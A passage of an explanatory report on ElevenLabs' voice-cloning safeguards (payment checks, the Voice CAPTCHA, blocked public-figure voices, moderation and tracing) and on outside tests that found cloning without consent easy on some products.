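# ElevenLabs' voice-cloning safeguards: consent checks, blocked voices, moderation and tracing

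## The two kinds of voice cloning and the misuse that led to the first restrictions

ElevenLabs sells software that generates speech. Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data company Palantir, founded it in 2022. Both are from Poland, where one monotone narrator usually reads all the parts in a foreign film. TechTarget's *ElevenLabs and the risks of voice-generating AI* says this gave them the idea for software that could put any content into any language or voice. In September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that a sale of employees' shares valued it at $22 billion and that business customers now bring in 55% of its revenue. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that annual recurring revenue stood at $700 million in late November.

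A voice clone is a copy of one person's way of speaking that software can apply to any text. The software learns timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation from recordings and uses them to generate new speech rather than splicing together recorded words. The clone can therefore say things the person never said, including in languages they do not speak. Eleven v4, presented in September in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), can make a voice recorded in one language speak more than 90 with a native accent. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people mistook an AI-generated voice for the real person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. That study predates Eleven v4, so listeners today probably do worse.

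### How the two methods work

ElevenLabs offers two methods of cloning. They differ in what happens to the speech model, the neural network that turns text into sound.

With Instant Voice Cloning, the user uploads or records a short sample. Each time the user enters text, the model takes the sample as an additional input and shifts its output towards that voice. This is called conditioning at inference time (when a finished model is used), and it leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains that the clone is therefore ready at once, and that its quality depends heavily on the sample, since background noise and compression carry over into the result. A clone made from calm narration may also sound like somebody else when the text calls for strong emotion. Rare accents and very distinctive voices come out worst because the model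 relies on its training data to approximate the voice.

In its current user guide, ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of clean audio for this method and says that going beyond two or three minutes improves little. The minimum is ten seconds in total, in files of at least five seconds each. At the start of 2023, the company asked for more than a minute. *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes* (Rakt, 2026), a report on Eleven v4, uses the ten-second figure in its headline.

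Professional Voice Cloning changes the model itself. The user uploads between 30 minutes and three hours of one person's speech, and the software fine-tunes the model on it, adjusting the model's parameters through further training to represent that voice better. The cloned voice stays consistent across moods and styles and reproduces details such as breathing and pacing. Fine-tuning usually takes three to six hours, plus time in a queue. The method requires a Creator plan or above, and ElevenLabs lets users clone only their own voice this way, even if another person consents. The other person has to create the clone on their own account and can then share it through a private link.

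The amount of audio required determines whose voice a stranger can copy. A voicemail greeting or a holiday video on a public profile can supply ten seconds to two minutes of speech. The recording can include other speakers, since ElevenLabs describes a separation step that isolates one voice from a meeting or an interview, with some loss of quality. Most private people don't have half an hour of clean, varied speech online, but podcasters, politicians and audiobook narrators do, often many times over. The length requirement therefore gives these public speakers almost no protection, and they depend almost entirely on the check that the voice belongs to the user.

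The lower quality of instant clones does not make them much safer. The security firm Recorded Future studied criminal uses of voice cloning, with ElevenLabs as its case study, in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023). It judged that the technology was most effective at the time for one-off samples, used for extortion, disinformation or the impersonation of executives. A twenty-second clip does not need a voice that stays consistent over a whole audiobook. The instant method also has the lighter consent check, according to Limebear's company article *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, which lists only a confirmation of consent for it and a voice verification for the professional method. However, the company's technical explainer describes verification for both.

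### January 2023

ElevenLabs released its open beta on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia*. Anyone could sign up for free, upload a one-minute clip to the Voice Lab feature, and have the cloned voice read up to 2,500 characters of text. People began misusing the tool less than a week after its release.

On Sunday 29 January, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted clips imitating famous voices. Cox was the first to report the clips, the next day, for Vice's technology site Motherboard. He described one in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and another in which a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Others imitated the podcaster Joe Rogan and a character from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*.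 Some of the clips were harmless jokes, but many were racist, homophobic, transphobic or violent.

The link to ElevenLabs was circumstantial at first. One 4chan post that collected many of the clips also linked to the beta, but Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* (2023) cautioned that other software might have produced some of them. The company wrote on Twitter that Monday that it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", without naming any. Reporters soon showed that the tool could do what 4chan's users appeared to have done with it. For *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023), reporters at The Verge cloned President Biden's voice in seconds and made it announce an invasion of Russia. They also produced threats and racist statements in cloned voices, and met no limits on content. On 4chan, they saw guides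 to finding sample audio of a target.

In those first days, some forum users claimed that ElevenLabs had already banned them, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). If they were telling the truth, the company could link at least some misuse to accounts before it had announced any new safeguard.

The fakes spread beyond 4chan. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023), an Associated Press report from 11 February, described a doctored news video in which Biden seemed to attack transgender people. The video had drawn hundreds of thousands of views that week. A fake Hillary Clinton read the same text, and a fake Bill Gates claimed that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS. Most Twitter users doubted that Biden would say such a thing, but some appeared to believe it. Recorded Future later attributed the Biden audio to the ElevenLabs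 beta.

### What the company considered and what it did

In its messages of 30 January, ElevenLabs asked the public for advice and suggested several safeguards. It could require payment details or a full identity document before anyone cloned a voice. It could also ask users to prove their right to the voice, for instance by submitting a recording of themselves reading a prompted text. The most drastic idea, according to Engadget, was to withdraw Voice Lab and have staff verify every cloning request by hand.

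Within about a day, the company had chosen the less strict measures on that list. It limited cloning to paid accounts, though free accounts kept the ready-made voices. It promised to release a public tool the following week that would let anyone check whether a clip came from its software; this became the AI Speech Classifier. It also said it was tracking and banning accounts that made harmful content. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* called the payment rule a new layer of identity verification. That overstates the rule, because a payment card gives some evidence of who the user is, but much less than a passport does. ElevenLabs did not announce the identity document requirement or the manual review.

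When Staniszewski spoke to TechTarget, ElevenLabs did not yet verify voices by having a person speak specific words. He said this traditional check was open to tampering, especially if a computer generated the words. For professional cloning, the company relied instead on written permission from the voice's owner. It later built a check of this kind, the Voice CAPTCHA, for professional cloning.

Explaining the restrictions, ElevenLabs said that free, anonymous accounts had made the malicious clips and that it could already trace any clip to a specific user. In messages that TweakTown quoted, the company conceded that payment details "won't always prevent abuse" but argued that they would make users less anonymous and more likely to think twice.

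The rule was supposed to work mainly by deterrence, and there is some evidence that it did. In May 2023, Recorded Future observed that viral clips made with ElevenLabs had shifted from offensive to comic after the change. Its analysts also found criminals reluctant to share samples of cloned voices, and thought that fear of exposure through payment data might be one reason. But the same report also contains evidence against the rule. The analysts considered prices on such platforms negligible, rarely above $5 a month. They saw more offers of other people's paid accounts, whose billing details would lead to the wrong person. They had also uploaded the voices of celebrities, politicians and executives to ElevenLabs without difficulty, since a payment check doesn't verify whose voice is in the recording.

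Lajka's report included two further objections. The first, from Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, was that by the time a clip is traced to its maker, "the damage is done": a fake of a chief executive announcing poor profits could move a share price long before anybody identified the account. The second was that abusers can go elsewhere. The Associated Press used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. But in 2023 a restriction at ElevenLabs still hindered abusers who wanted a convincing fake, since Recorded Future found the custom voices from the alternatives it sampled markedly worse than those from ElevenLabs.

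### The paid-plan rule today

Cloning still requires a paid plan, according to ElevenLabs' November 2026 price list, *Flexible pricing for your needs*. Instant Voice Cloning begins with the Starter plan, which costs $6 a month and includes about 30 minutes of generated speech and room for ten custom voices. Professional Voice Cloning begins with the Creator plan at $22 a month. In November, new subscribers could get their first Starter month for $1, an offer due to end on 1 December, according to a banner on ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* page.

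A six-dollar charge will not stop anyone who expects to gain from a fake, but the billing requirement gives ElevenLabs information about its users. In *An update on our preparation for elections*, the company explained that everyone who uses the cloning tools must give contact and payment details, which help it block accounts linked to fraud or high-risk regions at sign-up. A 2024 ElevenLabs safety page listed the requirement under accountability, next to the company's ability to trace audio. That seems the right place for it, since it filters out some bad accounts at sign-up and makes others easier to pursue afterwards. Other checks are needed to establish whether the speaker agreed to the clone.

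On ElevenLabs' *Safety* page the company presents its safeguards as layers, with later ones there to catch what earlier ones miss. A user who sets out to clone a voice meets them in roughly this order:

1. Sign-up and payment. The user gives contact and billing details and takes a paid plan.
2. Consent. For an instant clone, the user states that they have the right to copy the voice (self-attestation). For a professional clone, the user also reads a prompted text aloud, and the Voice CAPTCHA compares that reading with the uploaded recordings.
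3. No-Go Voices. The software compares the recordings with a list of high-risk people and is meant to refuse a match.
4. Moderation. Automated systems and human reviewers look for forbidden content in what the user generates.
5. Tracing and enforcement. The company can link a clip to the account that made it, ban the user and refer crimes to the police, while anyone outside can run a suspicious clip through the AI Speech Classifier.

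## Checking that the speaker agreed to be cloned

Once a user has a paid plan, the next check concerns the person in the recordings. For instant clones, ElevenLabs relies on the user's own attestation, made by ticking a box. Professional clones also require the Voice CAPTCHA, which is named after the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots but checks for one particular person.

### How the Voice CAPTCHA works

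ElevenLabs' *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice and Speak the Languages*, the post that opened professional cloning to the public, describes the check. After the user uploads the training recordings, the website displays a short text that they have to read aloud within 10 seconds. Software compares the voice in that reading with the voice in the uploads. If they match, the recordings go on to fine-tuning. After five failed attempts, the user has to ask the help centre to verify the voice manually.

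The company has since softened the last step. A user who has failed every attempt can wait 24 hours and try again, according to the June 2026 version of ElevenLabs' help page *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*. Support staff can also review the case and clear the failed attempts. Developers who build on the service can request manual verification by sending in documents, though ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* doesn't specify which ones count.

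ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a real-time recording of a "dynamically generated script". The fresh text is meant to stop people from using old recordings to pass the check. A podcaster's back catalogue may hold hundreds of hours of speech, but it is very unlikely to contain that exact passage. The software therefore has to test the words as well as the voice.

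The developer documentation contains evidence of both tests. For each attempt, ElevenLabs stores the text, whether the system accepted it, a similarity value and a Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Presumably the software transcribes the reading and measures how far the transcript differs from the prompt. That would explain why ElevenLabs advises users to read each line only once, since repeating a line would roughly double the transcript's length.

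The same help page recommends matching the microphone sound and speaking style of the original recordings. So the voice's real owner can fail the check because of a noisy room or an unusually flat delivery.

### The score, the threshold and the five attempts

The company has to choose a similarity threshold above which it treats two voices as the same. Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors (wrongful acceptance) but turns away more real owners (wrongful refusal). No threshold prevents both errors as long as some impostors score higher than some owners.

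The number of attempts matters as well. The rates in this example are invented. Suppose that a single attempt wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and wrongly refuses 10% of real owners, and that the attempts are independent of each other. An impostor needs to succeed only once in five attempts, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

An owner has to fail five times in a row to miss out, and the chance of that is

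0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

Five attempts make wrongful acceptance almost five times as likely, while wrongful refusal nearly disappears. A company that allows five attempts can therefore set a much stricter threshold without refusing many owners. If each attempt accepted 0.1% of impostors and refused 30% of owners (rates that are also invented), the full procedure would accept about 0.5% of impostors and refuse about 0.24% of owners. Letting people return after 24 hours raises the risk of wrongful acceptance again. If they get five new attempts, the impostor in the original example has ten in all and a 9.6% chance of success.

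Real attempts are not independent. An owner with a bad microphone will probably fail every time, as will an impostor with a very different voice, but the owner's sibling might pass on the first try. At the original rates, the chance that an impostor passes at least once in five attempts would therefore be between 1% and 4.9%, and the chance that an owner fails all five would be between 0.001% and 10%.

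ElevenLabs publishes neither the check's threshold nor its real error rates in its documentation. The developer page for submitting the reading, *Verify PVC verification captcha*, covers only the recording's format and the status message returned. Judging the check requires knowing how often the whole procedure, including retries, wrongly accepts a speaker. That rate is needed separately for random strangers and for people trying to deceive the system, because a test on strangers alone would make the check look better than it is.

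### What a match can prove

Even a voice comparison that never erred would leave most of the consent question open, because it would show only that someone with the voice in the recordings read the prompt. It would not show that this person holds the account, since the procedure compares one recording with another and does not check the speaker against the name on a payment card. ElevenLabs' rules allow users to make professional clones only of themselves, but the voices would still match if an employee read the prompt on a manager's account.

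A match also doesn't show what the speaker agreed to. A narrator might read out a few seconds of generated text with one audiobook in mind, not expecting the clone to be used in a political advertisement. Agreement to a particular use has to come from elsewhere, usually a contract.

ElevenLabs acknowledges in its technical explainer that "verification cannot guarantee that the provided recording truly belongs to the requester". It claims only that the requester was present and took part, and even that depends on the reading being live. Under its terms, whoever makes the clone is responsible for ensuring that its use is authorised.

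### Which clones go through the check

ElevenLabs has given conflicting accounts of which cloning methods include verification. In its technical explainer, as it stood in November 2026, the company wrote that both methods include a verification step based on the Voice CAPTCHA. On its Safety page that month, it mentioned "technological verification" only for Professional Voice Cloning.

The instructions for users support the narrower version. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* guide, as of November 2026, has the user upload or record audio, name the clone, confirm having "the right and consent" to clone the voice, and click a button to save it. The guide has no reading step. In ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning quickstart*, a guide for developers as of December 2026, a program sends a name and some audio files in one request and gets back the new voice's identifier. The example code doesn't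 include the confirmation about rights and consent, so these customers presumably made that promise when they accepted the terms earlier.

Other company pages from 2026 mostly agree. As of April, ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* lists the Voice CAPTCHA as a requirement for professional cloning. In September, Limebear described the instant check as less extensive, but the summary at the top of the same article lists "explicit consent and voice verification" for cloning in general. The company's elections article, last updated in October, doesn't specify a method.

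The developer documentation may explain part of the conflict. When a program creates an instant clone, the reply includes a field showing whether the voice "requires verification". By November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Create IVC voice* listed a second field, which the system fills in when the samples match a protected voice in the Voice Library. This library is the company's collection of voices that customers can add to their accounts. After a match, the new clone needs verification before anyone can use it, or the customer can add the library voice instead. The June copy of the page had only the general field, so the company apparently documented the library match between the two copies.

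The most plausible reading is that every professional clone must pass verification, while an instant clone needs it only in special cases. The only such case the company documents there is a match with a protected library voice. This protects voice actors who have put their voices in the library. Most private people haven't, so the only consent check on an instant clone of their voice is a box ticked by the person making the clone.

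### What happened when outsiders tried it

Two organisations tested how well the box prevents cloning without consent. The earlier test came from Proof News, an investigative news outlet, in June 2024. For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, its reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with eight tools and noted every technical hurdle they met. On ElevenLabs' $5 Starter plan, they found a box to tick, stating that the user had the "necessary rights or consents" and no illegal or harmful purpose. Sam Sklar, a company spokesperson, correctly replied that the professional version required the Voice CAPTCHA, but that check didn't protect anyone whose voice a stranger had copied with the cheaper version.

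Most of the tools Proof News tried had few barriers or none, though it cautioned that it had not covered every cloning tool or every possible misuse. LOVO's tool had an optional form for the voice owner's contact details. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told Proof News that companies should establish who owns a voice, and that the owner has authorised the upload, before the software accepts the file. The Voice CAPTCHA would do only part of this.

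Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a similar test in March 2025. Its director of technology policy described the test to a Senate subcommittee two months later in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025). The researchers picked six free or cheap products with differing safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice with each, using publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar self-attestation and had no technical means of confirming that the speaker agreed. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, would not make a clone until the user spoke.

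NBC Miami counted five products with safeguards that were easy to bypass, because it included Resemble AI. In its own announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports counted four companies that failed to take basic steps.

The test has clear limits. Consumer Reports chose the products partly for their variety, so the figure of four out of six can't be generalized to the industry. It used the voice of one employee, who was not a celebrity, so it didn't test the block on well-known voices. The researchers tested whether they could make a clone, not whether moderation would have caught a scam script afterwards. NBC Miami reported that the ElevenLabs clone cost $5, so the researchers almost certainly used the instant method, and the result doesn't show how well the Voice CAPTCHA works.

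None of this weakens the main finding about ElevenLabs, because one successful clone is enough to show that a product lacks a step. The company's instant-cloning guide from November 2026, twenty months after the test, still describes the same box.

Consumer Reports questioned the companies in November 2024, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs, in its response, listed customer screening, the Voice CAPTCHA and No-Go Voices among its existing safeguards, and said it was attaching signed metadata to its audio under the C2PA standard. This response doesn't address the criticism, because metadata can help to identify a fake only once it exists, the Voice CAPTCHA belonged to the other cloning method, and neither the screening nor the block on famous voices had stopped the researchers from copying their colleague.

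ElevenLabs met more of the recommendations Brookman presented than the headline result suggests. Consumer Reports wanted companies to collect names, email addresses and card details, offer a tool that detects their own audio, and block clones of influential people, and ElevenLabs had adopted versions of all three. Consumer Reports also asked for watermarks and filters against phrases common in scams, and wanted companies to consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of offering a do-it-yourself product. ElevenLabs' instant method clearly lacked a way to confirm the speaker's consent, such as having the speaker read a unique script.

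### How other companies ask for consent

Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, has the speaker record a statement of consent. Unlike the Voice CAPTCHA, this statement expresses agreement in words that the company can keep as evidence. It doesn't show what use of the clone the speaker agreed to unless it names one. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time for a first clone, which tested whether the speaker was present more than whether they agreed.

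People have got past both kinds of check. Proof News circumvented the script readings at Descript and at Veed, a video editor. IT Brew reported that Consumer Reports considered Descript's statement easy to bypass and got past Resemble AI's live recording, though the clone was not "compelling". Staniszewski was therefore right to worry early on that users could tamper with a spoken check. Neither Proof News nor Consumer Reports reported testing ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA, and whether it would resist the same attempts is unknown.

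A consent check may be worth having even if determined people can defeat it. Defeating it takes more effort than ticking a box, and someone who has faked a consent recording will find it hard to claim later that they misunderstood. NBC Miami called Descript's version "somewhat effective", which seems accurate.

Speechify, a text-to-speech company, has gone furthest in changing its rule. In mid-2026, its instant-cloning page asked developers for a consent record consisting of the speaker's full name and email address, which anybody could type in. On 27 July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company, arguing that it relied on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox". In its *Draft Complaint* (2026), the group says testers cloned both a private person and a public figure,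 calls an existing script-reading prompt easy to evade, and argues that presenting a weak safeguard as a real one deceives consumers.

Two months later, on 23 September, Speechify switched off the name-and-email record for every customer of its API, the interface through which other programs use the service. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement:

1. The developer enters the speaker's full name, and the system issues a phrase that expires quickly and works only once.
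2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer sends in that recording together with the sample for the clone.
3. The software transcribes the recording and checks it against the phrase. It also refuses the request if the reader is not the person in the sample.
4. Speechify keeps the recording as the consent record for that voice.

Speechify normally gives developers twelve months' notice of such a change. It shortened the period because cloning a voice without checking that the speaker agreed is, in its words, "a safety liability". It doesn't mention the complaint, so the timing at most suggests a connection. The new rule has gaps. Existing clones keep working, and Speechify lists a misread phrase, the wrong speaker and an unusable recording as reasons for refusal, but not a false name. The notice applies to the API, so it's unclear what users of Speechify's own apps have to do.

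Speechify applies this check even to clones made from a short sample. ElevenLabs has required a similar check for professional cloning since it opened that method to the public, but it doesn't generally require one for instant cloning. Speed can't be the whole reason for leaving it out, since reading a phrase aloud takes a few seconds.

Other designs tie the consent more closely to the clone. OpenAI requires two recordings, one in which the voice actor agrees to be cloned and one that serves as the sample, and it offers this kind of cloning only to eligible customers. In the demonstration that accompanies Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, the cloning model stays locked until the speaker says a consent phrase, and it then learns the voice from that recording. A developer can adapt the phrase to cover other recordings the speaker wants to include. The phrase could also name a purpose,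 so that the speaker agrees only to an audiobook, for example, but somebody would still have to enforce the limit.

Respeecher, which works mainly for film and game studios, has customers fill in a form about the voice and its intended use, and requires a signed agreement before it makes the clone. It does not use the automated test. Proof News surveyed eight tools and found that only Respeecher appeared to have a real process for verifying permission. This is the strongest of these checks on what the speaker agreed to, but it is slow and costly, and would be hard to apply to a product that millions of people use for a few dollars a month.

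Requiring every speaker to read a prompt aloud would also exclude some people who cannot speak. ElevenLabs says its technology serves people who have lost their speech through illness or accident, and some of them have only old recordings of their voice. ElevenLabs could let them use the document review it already offers for professional clones, and staff would need to review only the requests from people who cannot read the prompt.

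## Blocking well-known voices and moderating what is said

A user who is willing to lie can still tick the consent box. For well-known people, ElevenLabs has a further check that doesn't depend on the user's honesty. It screens uploads against the No-Go Voices list and should refuse a match. Moderation comes later and covers what users make a voice say.

### From a few candidates to celebrities

ElevenLabs introduced the block after someone used its software in January 2024 to make a robocall in which a fake President Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* dates the new rule to February. The rule initially covered only candidates in presidential or prime-ministerial elections. ElevenLabs announced that it would detect and prevent voices mimicking them, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom, and that it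 was working on other languages and election cycles.

ElevenLabs then widened the range of voices it blocks. Its help page *What are No-Go Voices?* at first described them as the voices of political figures, and later as those of "prominent public figures". Shortly before the US election of November 2024, the company said it was blocking the voices of hundreds of people, including elected officials and celebrities. Its 2026 elections statement lists public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures".

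ElevenLabs decides whom to add to its list of blocked voices, drawing on its own monitoring, current events, user reports and outside intelligence. It expands the list as new election cycles begin.

A longer list protects more people, but it also makes mistakes about everyone else more likely. The Voice CAPTCHA compares one voice with one other voice. No-Go Voices has to compare each upload with every voice on the list, so each new name adds a chance of refusing an innocent user who happens to sound similar. Suppose that a single comparison wrongly matches an unrelated voice once in 10,000 times (an invented rate) and that the comparisons are independent. With N names on the list, the chance of wrongly refusing an innocent user is

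1 − 0.9999ᴺ,

which is about 0.1% for ten names and 9.5% for 1,000. As with the Voice CAPTCHA, a stricter threshold would reduce these refusals but let more impostors through.

Some listed people also have good reasons to clone their own voices. ElevenLabs says it has helped lawmakers "reclaim their voices", and a strict block would stop those users unless staff made exceptions.

### The test of May 2024

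The most detailed public evidence about the block is now two and a half years old. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested the six publicly available cloning tools with the most web traffic: Descript, ElevenLabs, Invideo AI, PlayHT, Speechify and Veed. Its researchers took a sample of about two minutes from one public video of each of eight politicians. They then tried to use each tool to make each politician's voice say five false statements, for 240 runs in total. In four of the statements, the politician admitted to poor health, misuse of campaign money, rigged vote counts or lying. In the fifth, the politician told people not to vote because of bomb threats. A run counted as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

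The tools failed in 193 runs, or 80%. ElevenLabs did best, with 14 failures in 40 runs, while Speechify and PlayHT failed every time. The researchers published only totals for each tool, but they named the five politicians whose voices ElevenLabs refused to clone. At five statements each, those politicians account for exactly the 25 blocked runs, and the other three politicians account for the remaining 15 runs.

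| Politicians | Runs | Blocked | Convincing fakes | Unconvincing fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK: Biden, Harris, Trump, Sunak, Starmer | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| EU: Macron, von der Leyen, Breton | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

The overall failure rate of 35% is misleading, because the block stopped every run with a US or UK politician and none with an EU politician. This split matches the scope that ElevenLabs had announced in February, so the three EU politicians almost certainly weren't on the list. The test gives no sign that the software had trouble recognising the voices on the list.

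Applying the original rule to more countries would still have left out Macron and Breton. Huo (2024), in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*, notes that Macron was not on the ballot that year. Breton, a European commissioner, wasn't running for president or prime minister anywhere. To include people like them, a list has to be based on office or prominence, as the later versions are.

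The 25 refusals are weaker evidence than they appear, because ElevenLabs refused to make the clones at all. The five statements were therefore never tested, and the test amounts to one upload for each of five people. The researchers also used ordinary public recordings and did not report trying to disguise them. In 2024, 404 Media reported in *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* that its own tests had got past the block for Biden and for celebrities such as Taylor Swift.

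Even so, the block protected the politicians it covered better than a spoken consent statement did. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed each asked for a recording of a specific statement. The researchers generated those statements with other cloning tools, and the three products then made convincing fakes in 99 of 120 runs. Callum Hood, the centre's head of research, told NPR that vulnerabilities in some tools make all of them more vulnerable.

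ElevenLabs told NPR that it blocks the voices of public figures "at high risk of misuse", recognised "that there is further work to be done", and hoped competitors would introduce similar features. By the autumn it had expanded its list of blocked voices to hundreds of people, which at least partly answers the main criticism.

No outside group seems to have published a comparable test since, and the Consumer Reports test of 2025 didn't cover the block.

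Senator Maggie Hassan has asked for figures that would help fill the gap. In a letter of 16 April, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked Staniszewski how many attempts to clone a listed voice ElevenLabs had detected, how many it had stopped in real time, how many had succeeded, and what success rate it estimated. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) quotes a company statement about "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including the block on celebrities and public figures and both automated and human review.

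ElevenLabs can't calculate the success rate from its own logs, because they don't record the clones that nobody noticed. To measure it, testers would have to upload recordings of listed people and count the refusals. They would also have to upload recordings of unlisted people to find out how often the software wrongly refuses them.

### How moderation works

ElevenLabs uses moderation to enforce its usage rules. According to extracts collected by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in April 2024 the company prohibited fraud, illegal impersonation and deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. Its election rules also prohibited voter suppression, unapproved political advertising and the impersonation of candidates or elected officials "for non-satirical purposes". That autumn, the company announced stricter rules that prohibited all political campaigning with its tools.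 Its summary of the new ban on mimicking candidates and officials no longer mentioned satire.

Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated in October 2026, even a failed attempt to break the rules counts as a violation. The policy also applies to products that other companies build with ElevenLabs' technology, and to offline and on-device installations. In an offline installation, the text presumably never reaches ElevenLabs' servers, so the company's usual moderation couldn't check it.

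For content that does reach its systems, the company describes three steps:

1. Before generation, automated systems look for content such as child sexual exploitation, hate speech, scams and fraud. They can block some of it, in which case no audio ever exists.
2. After generation, software may classify the content, which helps staff to find and investigate possible violations.
3. Human reviewers consider the purpose of the content and the circumstances around it, and the company can then act against the account.

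By late 2024, ElevenLabs also had a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) specifically for political material. In January of that year, Staniszewski said five of his company's 40 people were devoted to handling content, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

The company needs human reviewers because harmful clips are presumably rare among all the clips users generate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 clips in a million are scams, and that a filter flags 90% of the scams and 1% of everything else. The filter would flag 90 scams and 9,999 harmless clips, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If ElevenLabs blocked everything the filter flagged, it would mostly stop novelists, game studios and people who make fraud-awareness videos. If it sent every flagged clip to a reviewer instead, a scammer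 could use the clip while it waited for review. Automatic blocking therefore makes most sense for content that is forbidden in almost any context.

The 2024 test also contains some evidence about moderation that its totals don't show. All 15 runs with EU politicians produced audio, so ElevenLabs' software must have generated three fake warnings that bomb threats at polling stations had delayed an election, although the company's rules already prohibited voter suppression. Invideo AI's filter refused this statement for two of the politicians but allowed it when the researchers entered the same prompt again. ElevenLabs announced its political classifier later that year, so its systems may well catch such a warning now.

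The other statements would be harder to catch. In one, the politician confesses that strong pills have wiped out most of the past year. The text alone could be a line from a radio play, and it becomes election disinformation only when a recognisable candidate appears to say it.

### What gets past both

A text filter has no information about whose voice will speak the words or whether that person consented. A message asking a parent to ring back on a new number looks harmless, but in a stolen voice it can be the start of a fraud. ElevenLabs could in principle apply stricter rules to text spoken by a politician's clone, but it would first have to recognise the politician's voice, and if it can do that, it should already have refused to make the clone.

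The list doesn't protect private people, who matter most in fraud because scammers need a voice the victim trusts, more often a relative's or a boss's than a film star's. Hassan's letter describes a scheme that took around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that their relatives were in trouble. One victim recalled hearing "my son's voice full of terror". In 2019, a manager at a British energy company sent more than $240,000 abroad on the instructions of his boss's cloned voice. A list of widely recognised figures would not have included the son, and probably not the boss. Hassan didn't link either case to ElevenLabs, which was founded only in 2022.

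Some frauds don't require a cloned voice. A scammer posing as a bank employee can use one of the ready-made voices, which neither the consent check nor No-Go Voices is designed to prevent. Moderation is more likely to catch this kind of fraud, because the scammer usually has to mention an account, a password or a payment. Hassan asked ElevenLabs whether it flags phrases common in scams, how often it updates any list of prohibited terms, and whether it detects users who pose as officials.

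ElevenLabs argues that its protections overlap, so that "if one layer is evaded, others remain". This is a good argument when the layers fail for different reasons. If No-Go Voices missed 20% of the cases that both layers should catch, and moderation independently missed 20%, only 4% would get past both. With the fake bomb warnings, a moderation filter could have stopped the words after No-Go Voices had missed the voice.

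The argument is much weaker for a private person's voice reading an ordinary sentence. No-Go Voices misses every such case by design, and a text filter misses nearly all of them, so using both is hardly better than using one. Reviewers might still notice something odd about the account, such as clones of many unrelated people, but probably only after the account had generated some audio.

ElevenLabs admits that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and sometimes miss malicious ones. A user who faces an enforcement action gets a notice explaining how to appeal, but someone whose voice a stranger has cloned may have no account and may not know that the clone exists. ElevenLabs has a form for reporting the unauthorised use of a voice, which that person can use only after learning about the clip.

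In a letter to Staniszewski on 16 March, Senator Mark Warner (2026) urged the makers of generative AI to look for impersonation campaigns that use their products and to contact the victims promptly. He also suggested a separate reporting tool for public figures. He sent the same requests to other technology companies, including Adobe, Google and Meta. Warner was following up on an industry accord against deceptive AI in the 2024 elections, which ElevenLabs was among the first to sign.

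The elections statement that ElevenLabs published in July describes monitoring and enforcement but doesn't mention contacting the people whom users imitate. Contacting people on the No-Go list should be fairly easy, since the company already knows from the match whose voice the user tried to copy. For anyone else, staff would first have to work out whose voice it was.

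## Tracing audio to an account and acting on it

Once a harmful clip is circulating, the remaining task is to find out who made it and stop them from making more. Somebody first has to recognise the clip as ElevenLabs audio. Then the company has to match it to an account, somebody has to connect the account to a person, and the company or the police have to act.

The tools that outsiders can use indicate whether a clip came from ElevenLabs, but identifying the account requires the company's internal records. In its 2026 elections statement, ElevenLabs says its systems can trace content to the account that created it, but doesn't explain how. Staff could search the text that users entered, or compare the clip with stored audio. A text search would work even on a very poor recording if the company still had the text.

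### Recognising ElevenLabs audio

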